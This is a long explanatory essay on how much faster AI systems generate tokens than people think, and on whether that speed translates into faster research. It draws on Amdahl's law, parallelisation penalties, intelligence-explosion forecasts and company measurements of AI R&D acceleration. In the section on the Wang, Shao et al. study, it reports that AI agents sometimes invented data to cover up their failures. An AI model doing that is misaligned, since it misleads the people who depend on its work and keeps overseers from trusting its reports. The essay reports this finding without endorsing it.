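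GPU clock rates rose much less than token speed over this period. Nvidia's A100 has a top clock rate of 1.41 gigahertz and the later H100 reaches 1.98, according to AnandTech's *NVIDIA Blackwell Architecture and B200/B100 Accelerators Announced*. Chips and Cheese's *Nvidia’s B200* found that the next generation runs at clock speeds similar to those of the fastest H100. Moving from A100s to B200s would therefore have raised the clock rate by only about 40%, while token speed rose more than sixfold between GPT-4 in April 2023 and the standard version of GPT-5.6 Sol.

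The B200 is nevertheless a much better chip for running models. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek R1 · Chip Comparison* compares each chip's total output when every user of the model DeepSeek R1 receives 71 tokens a second. An H100 produces 281 tokens a second and a B200 produces 2,846. The model runs no faster for each user, but a company serving it needs only about a tenth as many B200s as H100s.

Better software helped too. OpenAI used its own internal models to improve the programs behind GPT-6 Astra's Ultrafast mode, according to Harris.

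### What a token is worth

Some very poor models would also have scored high on the 500-token measure. The smallest model in the 2023 tests, with 70 million weights, wrote 31,809 tokens a minute, 64 times the human rate, but models of that size struggle to write a coherent page. Steinhardt found that within a model family, speed fell roughly with the 0.6th power of size, so a model ten times as large ran at about a quarter of the speed. Gemma's 412 and Fable's 12 are therefore speeds for different kinds of thinking.

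Even models of similar quality need very different numbers of tokens. In tests of AI programming agents, Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) found that Astra scored about the same as Claude Opus 5 with one fifth of the tokens, and slightly better than GPT-5.6 Sol with one third. If Astra and Opus generated tokens at the same speed and spent no time on anything else, Astra would finish in one fifth of the time. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* describes both new models as giving better results on demanding tasks with fewer output tokens.

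Much of what a model writes is reasoning that comes before its answer. Artificial Analysis found that Claude Fable 5.2, at its highest effort setting, takes 231.55 seconds on average to reach the first token of an answer. At 103 tokens a second, that is enough time for nearly 24,000 tokens, which by the yardstick would take a person 48 minutes to think. But if a person could answer the same question after four minutes of thinking, the model would not answer any sooner, despite writing 12 times as fast.

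Fable 5.2, which ranks first of 74 models on the company's index of intelligence, is also one of the slowest to complete a task. It scored 65, against a median of 40. To reach that score, it produced 275 million tokens, compared with a median of 72.8 million, and took 44.1 minutes per task, compared with 12.9. Only one of the 73 models with a measured time was slower. These figures don't show how long a weaker model would have needed to do equally good work, or whether it could have done it at all.

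Lower accuracy can offset a gain in speed, as a test by the software company GitLab shows. GPT-6 Astra completed a typical programming run 43.4% faster than GPT-5.6 Sol and used 42.7% fewer tokens, so nearly all of the gain seems to have come from writing less. But Astra's changes passed the benchmark's tests in only 63.3% of tasks, compared with 76.7% for Sol. If "43.4% faster" means that much less time, Astra took about 31% less time per solved task. GitLab recommends Astra for routine work that people will review anyway, and suggests Sol when a change has to be right the first time.

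Comparing human thought with model output in tokens per minute can also understate the model's relative speed, because its output is often finished prose or working code. Steinhardt noted that people produce such things far more slowly than they think. A person who thinks at 500 tokens a minute would still have to turn those thoughts into a report or a program.

### Timing whole jobs

Timing whole jobs avoids having to decide how much work a token represents, and usually shows a smaller advantage for fast hardware. *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast with OpenAI* (Er, 2026) reports a test by Cerebras, which makes the chips used for Ultrafast mode. Cerebras engineers ran GPT-5.6 Sol with and without Ultrafast mode on GDPval, a set of professional tasks such as writing legal briefs and building financial models. Ultrafast mode generates tokens up to 14 times faster, but it completed the tasks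 5.6 times faster, with no loss of quality.

The difference gives a rough idea of how much time goes to other things. Let f be the share of the original time that the model spent generating tokens. If that part became 14 times shorter and the rest stayed the same, then:

1 ÷ (1 − f + f/14) = 5.6

This gives f = 0.88. The other 12% of the time would go to running programs, opening files and similar work, so a model that generated tokens instantly would finish only about 8.7 times as fast as the standard version. The estimate is rough because 14 is the highest speed-up rather than an average, but it shows that the other parts of a job soon limit the gain from faster thinking.

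Cerebras also gave GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast and Claude Fable 5 the 2,500 questions of Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge in many fields. Sol took 11 hours 11 minutes. Fable took 78 hours 27 minutes, seven times as long, with comparable accuracy. By Er's figures, Sol generated tokens 11 times as fast. These are a vendor's tests of its own product, and they compare one AI system with another.

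AI agents can take a long time to do work that involves clicking through ordinary software. In OpenAI's simulations of a computer-use benchmark, GPT-6 Astra needed about 40 minutes per task and GPT-5.6 Sol about 75. Astra also scored higher, 72.6% to 65.7%.

In OpenAI's original GDPval study, from 2025, experienced professionals from 44 occupations took about seven hours on average to complete a task. Other experts compared their work with the models' without knowing which was which, and judged the best model's work as good or better in a little under half of cases. OpenAI reported that models completed the tasks roughly 100 times faster than the professionals, which would mean about four minutes per task.

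The factor of 100 counts only the models' running time. When OpenAI also counted the time an expert would spend checking the result and, if it was not good enough, redoing the task, the speedup from its own best model, GPT-5, fell to less than a factor of two.

For example, suppose a model does a seven-hour task in four minutes, an expert spends an hour checking the result, and half the results are so poor that the expert has to do the task from scratch. The average time is 4 + 60 + 210 minutes, or just over four and a half hours, which is 1.5 times faster than the expert alone. A model that finished in 40 seconds would save only another three minutes. If nine results in ten were good enough, the average would fall to 106 minutes, four times faster than the expert alone. Someone who never checked the results would get the full factor of 100.

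*How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (Wang, Shao and colleagues, 2025) compared people and AI agents on the same tasks in data analysis, engineering, writing and other fields. The agents finished 88.3% faster. If that means they took 88.3% less time, they were about eight and a half times as fast. However, their work was worse, and they sometimes invented data to cover up their failures. Both of these studies tested models from 2025, and better models should need less correction.

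ARC-AGI-3, a recent benchmark, counts the actions that people and AI systems take in small interactive games whose rules they have to discover by trial and error. Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs it, told OpenAI that GPT-6 Astra used its actions more efficiently than the human baseline on 96% of levels. How long the model takes to finish a game would still depend on how long it thinks before each action.

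## From faster thinking to faster research

A digital mind that thinks 100 times faster than a person would finish research projects 100 times sooner only if those projects consisted entirely of thinking. Researchers also wait for experiments, training runs and colleagues, and thinking faster does not by itself shorten those waits. How much speed helps research depends on how long the waits are and whether a fast mind can find ways around them.

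### Amdahl's law

In 1967 the computer architect Gene Amdahl pointed out that extra processors speed up only the part of a program that they can share, so the remaining part limits the gain. His formula works for any job in which one part gets faster and the rest does not. If thinking takes a share f of a project's time and becomes s times faster, then:

speed-up of the project = 1 ÷ (1 − f + f/s)

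Suppose a project takes ten weeks, with nine spent thinking and one spent on a training run. Someone who thinks 100 times faster would finish the thinking in about 15 hours, but the training run would still take a week. The project would take 7.6 days instead of 70, which is about nine times faster.

| Share of time spent thinking | Thinking 10 times faster | 100 times | 10,000 times | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
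| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10.0 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 99 | 100 |

If a project is 90% thinking and 10% waiting, raising thinking speed from 100 to 10,000 times human speed makes the whole project only about 9% faster. Whether digital minds could think thousands or millions of times faster than people therefore matters little to most research, unless something also shortens the waiting.

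What researchers wait for depends on their field. Biologists wait for cells to grow, drug developers wait for patients to respond, and nearly everyone waits for other people to read drafts and approve budgets. In AI research, the longest waits are often for computers. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) describes a typical month at an AI company in which each team does one small training run a week and even smaller runs in between to test the code.

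At 100 times human speed, a week's wait would feel like almost two years. In Amdahl's formula, this extra thinking time doesn't shorten the wait. That is often too pessimistic, because a researcher with two years to prepare could design a smaller experiment, find a bug that would have ruined it, or work out how to stop it as soon as the result is clear.

### One fast mind or many copies

A company that can run one digital researcher can usually run many, but each extra researcher adds less than the one before. Researchers duplicate one another's work, spend time keeping each other informed, and have to wait for others to finish before starting some tasks. Economists often represent this by assuming that N researchers make N^λ times as much progress as one, where λ (lambda) is a number between 0 and 1. The gap between this and N times as much progress is called the parallelisation penalty.

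If λ is 0.5, a hundred copies of a mind make ten times as much progress as one. A single mind that becomes 100 times faster could make 100 times as much progress if nothing else holds it up. It takes the same steps in the same order but spends less time on each. Both options involve the same amount of thinking, so serial speed is valuable even to a company that has plenty of throughput.

For a group of N researchers who each work s times faster than a person, the formula becomes:

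progress = s × N^λ

A company can use this to choose between the speed and the number of copies it runs. Under the ideal rule for splitting a language model over more chips, it could replace 125 copies with one that runs 25 times faster. This trade speeds up research only if λ is below two thirds. If λ is 0.5, having 125 times fewer copies cuts progress by a factor of 11, but with the extra speed, research still goes 2.2 times faster overall. If λ is 0.8, the same trade nearly halves the pace of research.

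The economist Phil Trammell thinks the usual formula overestimates what very large groups can do, because N^λ grows without limit as N increases. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026), he gives the example of a factory that makes robots. No number of extra engineers would double the factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find, install and test improvements, probably several times over. He proposes that a field can use only a limited number of researchers at any moment, and that better tools for dividing and recombining work raise this ceiling. If the ceiling rises more slowly than the number of AI researchers, progress accelerates less than the standard models predict, or settles at a steady rate.

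Copies of an AI could be easier to coordinate than people. A new copy starts with everything the others know, and it can read their code and experiment logs without years of training. But the copies also share blind spots. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

Experiments have serial depth too. A training run adjusts a model's weights many times, and each adjustment starts from the result of the last. As Trammell points out, more chips let a company run more experiments side by side, but shortening a single experiment takes technical advances such as faster chips. Stalled clock rates can therefore hold back AI research even if the researchers think quickly. Faster chips could shorten both the thinking and the experiments, which would make Amdahl's limit matter less.

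### 1.8 million years of work in 2.4 months

In 2023, Steinhardt forecast that language models in 2030 would run at five times human speed, and he also estimated how many copies a company could run. Training a model takes as much computing as running it an enormous number of times, so a company that can train a model can also run many copies of it. The computing used to train GPT-3 could instead have produced 900 billion tokens, which would take a person thinking at 380 words a minute about 3,400 years.

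Steinhardt expected this ratio to grow. He estimated that the training budget of a leading model in 2030 would be enough for 1.8 million years of work at human speed, with a range of 400,000 to 10 million. If 1.8 million copies ran at five times human speed, each would do a year's work in 2.4 months.

The 1.8 million years measure an amount of computing, so how soon the copies finish depends on how many chips the company has. The chips that trained the model would take as long to do this work as they took to train it. If training lasted 1.2 years, the longest Steinhardt assumed, the company would need six times as many chips to finish in 2.4 months. He thought a company with a strong reason might run ten times as many copies as its training chips allow, so a sixfold increase is a stretch but not absurd. In his faster version, 360,000 copies at 125 times human speed each do a year's work in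 three days. That would multiply the number of chips needed by another 25, because the company would have to do the same amount of computing in three days instead of 73.

The researcher Rose Hadshar calculated that matching 1.8 million years of work in 2.4 months would take about 40 million people working ordinary hours. The world has around 30 million software engineers, and Germany's labour force is about 44 million. Steinhardt estimated that a million copies learning in parallel could gain 2,500 years of experience a day. By Hadshar's count, that is more than ten times the work of all the world's AI researchers, who together put in nearly 200 years a day.

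How much progress extra work produces depends on whether it comes from more researchers or faster ones. If λ is 0.5, ten times as many researchers at human speed make 3.2 times as much progress. Twice as many researchers who each think five times as fast do the same amount of work but make seven times as much progress.

Steinhardt did not count time spent on experiments in his calculation, but he listed the cost of experiments as an obstacle, along with gaps in the models' skills and their need for supervision. He guessed that a model in 2030 could work for several human-equivalent days before somebody had to reset or redirect it. People would then have to check each copy every few hours if it ran at five times human speed, and roughly every quarter of an hour at 125 times. At the higher speed, supervision would become a bottleneck unless the models also became more reliable.

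### Thirty times faster and thirty times as many

In AI 2027, a scenario published in 2025, an AI company automates its own research. Many of its numbers come from a forecast by Kokotajlo and Lifland. One of their milestones is a "superhuman AI researcher", which does the job of the best human researcher 30 times faster and is cheap enough for the company to run 30 of them for every human researcher it employs. They measure speed by the time needed to finish a task.

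They expected the company to run 200,000 copies at about 400 tokens a second each, or 48 times the human rate of 500 tokens a minute. They also thought a few copies might run on specialised chips at up to 2,000 tokens a second. But they counted the 200,000 copies as only 50,000 workers who do tasks 30 times faster than the best people. The copies would therefore produce as many tokens as 9.6 million people while doing the work of 1.5 million, so the forecast allows about six times as many tokens per job as a person would need.

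To estimate what this would do for research, Kokotajlo and Lifland first imagined that everyone at the company worked 30 times faster while the supply of chips stayed the same. Each researcher would then have a thirtieth as much computing power per hour of thinking. In a poll of six AI safety researchers, the median estimate was that research would go 60% as fast with a tenth of the computing power. Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered this to 40%, because work at the leading companies uses more computing power, and extrapolated to 22% for a thirtieth. Multiplying 30 by 22% gives research that is about 7 times faster. With the poll's 60%, the same method would have given about 14 times.

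They guessed that having 30 times as many workers would multiply progress by another 3. By their estimates, making workers 30 times faster would help more than twice as much as having 30 times as many, even though the faster workers have to compete for the same chips. After allowing for higher skill and for copies that all think alike, they estimated progress at about 25 times the human-only rate, or a year's worth of algorithmic improvement every two weeks.

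These numbers are uncertain. When Kokotajlo and Lifland instead multiplied together separate guesses for each benefit, they got 417, which they rejected as too high. In an earlier survey, five current and former employees of AI companies estimated how fast overall AI progress would be with 30 copies of every colleague, each working 30 times faster. Their answers ranged from 1.5 to 20 times the usual pace and averaged about 5. Kokotajlo and Lifland multiplied that average by two to count only progress in software, and by two and a half to account for the AIs' greater skill.

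The forecast is more modest for an AI that can code superbly but can't choose which experiments to run. Coding becomes about 100 times faster, but research becomes only five times faster. Amdahl's formula gives the same result if coding takes 81% of a project's time. The forecast's figure is instead based on a guess about how much abundant coding could relieve a shortage of chips. For example, a company could give all its chips to its most urgent project, because that team would no longer leave them idle while it wrote code.

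The essay *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* disputes such large speed-ups. In the discussion *Couldn't the Amdahl's Law argument work in the opposite direction*, one participant argues that the slowest step limits a complicated process however fast the other steps become. Another replies that the milestones already allow for this, since a superhuman researcher has to beat people at every research skill, including any that would otherwise be the bottleneck. That answers the objection for human skills, but a training run would still take as long as before.

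In their December update, *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), the scenario's forecasters put the full automation of coding three to five years later than in their earlier model, largely because they now expect AI to speed up research less before then. The new model sets λ for coding at about 0.5, so 100 coders working in parallel count as one coder who works ten times as fast. It then combines this labour with computing power to estimate how many experiments the company can run.

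The exact size of the penalty may not affect the predicted dates much. In *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, uses a model with separate diminishing returns for labour and computing power. It found that the predicted date depended most on how quickly ideas get harder to find and how quickly automation spreads, while the other settings had modest effects.

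### Whether computing power sets a ceiling

Faster progress in algorithms could lead to still faster progress, because better algorithms produce better AI researchers. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) argues that this feedback could be strong enough to overcome diminishing returns, even without new hardware. The main objection is that AI researchers need chips to test their ideas.

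Economists have a standard formula for a process that needs two inputs. Here the inputs are thinking and computing power, both measured relative to today, and the result is the pace of progress:

pace = [½ × computing^ρ + ½ × thinking^ρ]^(1/ρ)

The number ρ (rho) describes how easily one input can replace the other. If ρ is below zero and the supply of chips stays fixed, the pace cannot exceed 2^(−1/ρ), no matter how many AI researchers there are or how fast they think.

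| ρ | Pace with 100 times as much thinking | Pace with unlimited thinking |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 3.9 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 6.0 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 7.7 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 10 | no limit |

The top row is Amdahl's law for a project that is half thinking. Progress has no ceiling in the bottom row, but a hundredfold increase in thinking still makes it only ten times faster. The choice of ρ matters most for the distant future, when there might be many thousands of times more thinking than today.

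Researchers at Epoch AI argued for a low ceiling. One study of American manufacturing implies that ρ is about −0.4 for workers and machinery, which would limit AI research to about six times its present pace. Tom Davidson replied in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that he expects ρ for AI research to be between −0.2 and 0, though economists' estimates range from −1.2 to −0.15. A ceiling below ten times the present pace seems implausible to him because a vast supply of expert thinking could improve experiments in so many ways.

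He also points out that economists measured the effect of hiring more factory workers, not of making workers smarter or faster at thinking. The objection is fair, since faster workers avoid much of the parallelisation penalty, but it isn't decisive, because they also use up their share of the chips sooner.

Another argument is that experiments, rather than chips, are the scarce input. When algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments with models of a given ability. Sceptics answer that only experiments on models close in size to the largest ones count, because a trick that works in a small model often fails in a big one. Davidson replies that the number of such experiments the world could run has fallen over the past ten years, because training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips. Progress in algorithms should have slowed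 if these experiments were the bottleneck, but it did not.

Davidson estimates a 10 to 40% chance of a large software-only explosion, in which better algorithms multiply the effect of existing chips by at least 100,000 within a year. He thinks a shortage of chips is unlikely to stop such an explosion early on but could well do so later.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, uses the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024 to estimate the elasticity of substitution. This measures how strongly a company shifts from one input to another when their relative prices change. If it is above 1, either input can substitute for the other, but if it is below 1, a shortage of one limits progress no matter how much there is of the other.

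Whitfill and Wu's estimate depended on what they counted. Computing power became much cheaper relative to salaries, and the companies shifted their spending towards it, which suggests an elasticity of about 2.6. But the largest models also grew, so each full-scale experiment became more expensive. When Whitfill and Wu counted these experiments instead of raw computing power, they got an elasticity of −0.1. Their model doesn't allow negative values, but this one is close enough to zero to be a statistical error, and zero would mean that extra thinking is useless without extra experiments. They slightly prefer the version that counts experiments. Their data come from only four companies and include a good deal of guesswork, for example about how much computing went to research rather than training.

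A more recent guess is closer to Davidson's view. In a July note on Anthropic's programmers, a researcher at METR (2026) suggested that overall research would go twice as fast once AI made each researcher about 3.5 times as productive. That is a slightly larger speedup than the bottom row of the table would give. But the disputed values of ρ all give fairly similar answers for productivity increases this small.

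The forecasts treat the three ingredients differently:

| Forecast | Speed | Copies | Computing power for experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steinhardt | 5 or 125 times human speed | 1.8 million, or 360,000 at the higher speed | An obstacle, but not in the calculation |
| Kokotajlo and Lifland | Tasks take a thirtieth of the time | 30 per human researcher | Fixed, which cuts a factor of 30 to 7 |
| *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* | Part of "serial" labour | Number of coders to the power of 0.5 | A separate input alongside labour |
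| Davidson | Part of total thinking | Part of total thinking | Fixed, with a ceiling probably above 30 |

*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, a later work by Davidson and Houlden, separates copies from other kinds of labour. It has one parameter for diminishing returns to parallel labour, and others for the initial speed-up from automation and the distance to the limits of software.

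### What AI companies have measured

AI companies now use AI enough in their own research that the amount of work it does can be compared with the pace of progress. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that by mid-August, agents were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human labour. Experiments per active experimenter reached their highest level since records began in January 2025, although OpenAI's supply of chips had also grown. OpenAI cautioned that overall progress probably wouldn't keep pace with these figures, and named computing power as one limit.

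That August, new security rules forced researchers to cut their chip use for one kind of experiment with OpenAI's most advanced models by 59% in a week. They moved other experiments onto the freed chips, which made up for about 85% of the drop. This is some evidence that chips are scarce, because more of them would have sat idle if researchers had been short of ideas or of time to write code.

OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report (November 2026) shows how unevenly AI speeds up the work. Agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, 35% at launching them and 25% at writing the code that serves models to users. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) adds that researchers could test experimental tools in one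 day instead of several, but often had to correct work that looked finished. Choosing what to try is one of the slow parts. Most researchers asked about OpenAI's two latest models still credited the main ideas to people.

OpenAI also asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answers to two separate questions were 40% of their team's headcount and 30% of its computing power. Taken literally, the first answer means that six people with agents do as well as ten without them, so the agents make each person about 1.7 times as productive. Together, the answers suggest that losing 30% of the computing power would hurt about as much as losing 40% of the staff.

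Agents' working time has grown far faster than the measured rate of progress. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian account of the November report, says that agents' daily work per researcher rose elevenfold, from half a working day to 5.7 working days. On OpenAI's internal version of an index of AI abilities, the best models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025. That is about 17% faster than the 14 points a year since late 2024 estimated by Epoch AI, which created the index. Most of the extra agent work is recent, and some of its effect may show up only in later models.

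The acceleration looks larger at Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) followed an 11-week investigation with access to internal data. METR estimated that the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), as reported in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and tentatively credited AI with about 80% of the acceleration.

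Anthropic's employees said in informal polls that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. If their answers were accurate, AI would have to speed up about 55% of the research process for Amdahl's formula to account for the difference between 12 and 2. But METR regarded the polls as very weak evidence, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA y ahora sus modelos* (2026), so much of the difference may come from employees overestimating the benefit.

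The estimate of 1.9 is uncertain too. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the tests, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. Anthropic also removed from the published report most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, so outsiders can't check the conclusion properly.

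Commentators have read the same evidence in opposite ways. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says that the acceleration is several months ahead of AI 2027's timeline and that full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their own successors, may be less than a year away. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. He also calculates that the longest tasks AI completes 80% of the time take a person about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, far less than the tasks in AI 2027. Both could be partly right, since AI that people have to check every few minutes can still help them work faster.

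None of these measurements isolates the effect of thinking speed, because the companies also bought more chips and their agents became more capable and more numerous.

### Research that is nearly all thinking

Pure mathematics requires less waiting than any other field. Mathematicians don't need a laboratory, and software can check a formal proof without a colleague's help. This is why Steinhardt chose mathematics as his clearest example. In 2023 he expected that by 2030 one company's models could, every few days, produce at least ten times as much mathematics as the world's mathematicians produce in a year.

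A comment on *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* uses mathematics as a test case for the essay's argument. Suppose somebody emulated the 1,000 best mathematicians, made a billion copies of each and ran them all at 1,000 times human speed. The commenter expects mathematics would advance more than 1,000 times faster. If the essay's objections held for reasons unrelated to computing power, they should apply to these mathematicians too, which the commenter doesn't find believable. If the commenter is right, the case against very fast AI research has to rest on the shortage of chips for experiments.

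The commenter's figure is lower than the usual formula would give. With λ at 0.5, a billion times as many mathematicians working 1,000 times faster would speed up progress more than 30 million times. Trammell's ceiling would rule that out, because nobody has tools for coordinating a trillion mathematicians. The 1,000-fold speed-up doesn't depend on coordinating more mathematicians, but it requires that they spend almost no time waiting. If a mathematician spends two hours of a 2,000-hour working year (0.1%) waiting for other people, Amdahl's law halves the speed-up to 500.

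People following the results would still read at about 300 words a minute. If the digital mathematicians had to wait for people to approve each theorem before using it, the field would advance at human speed. If they relied on software to check the proofs, they could keep building on one another's work while people caught up.
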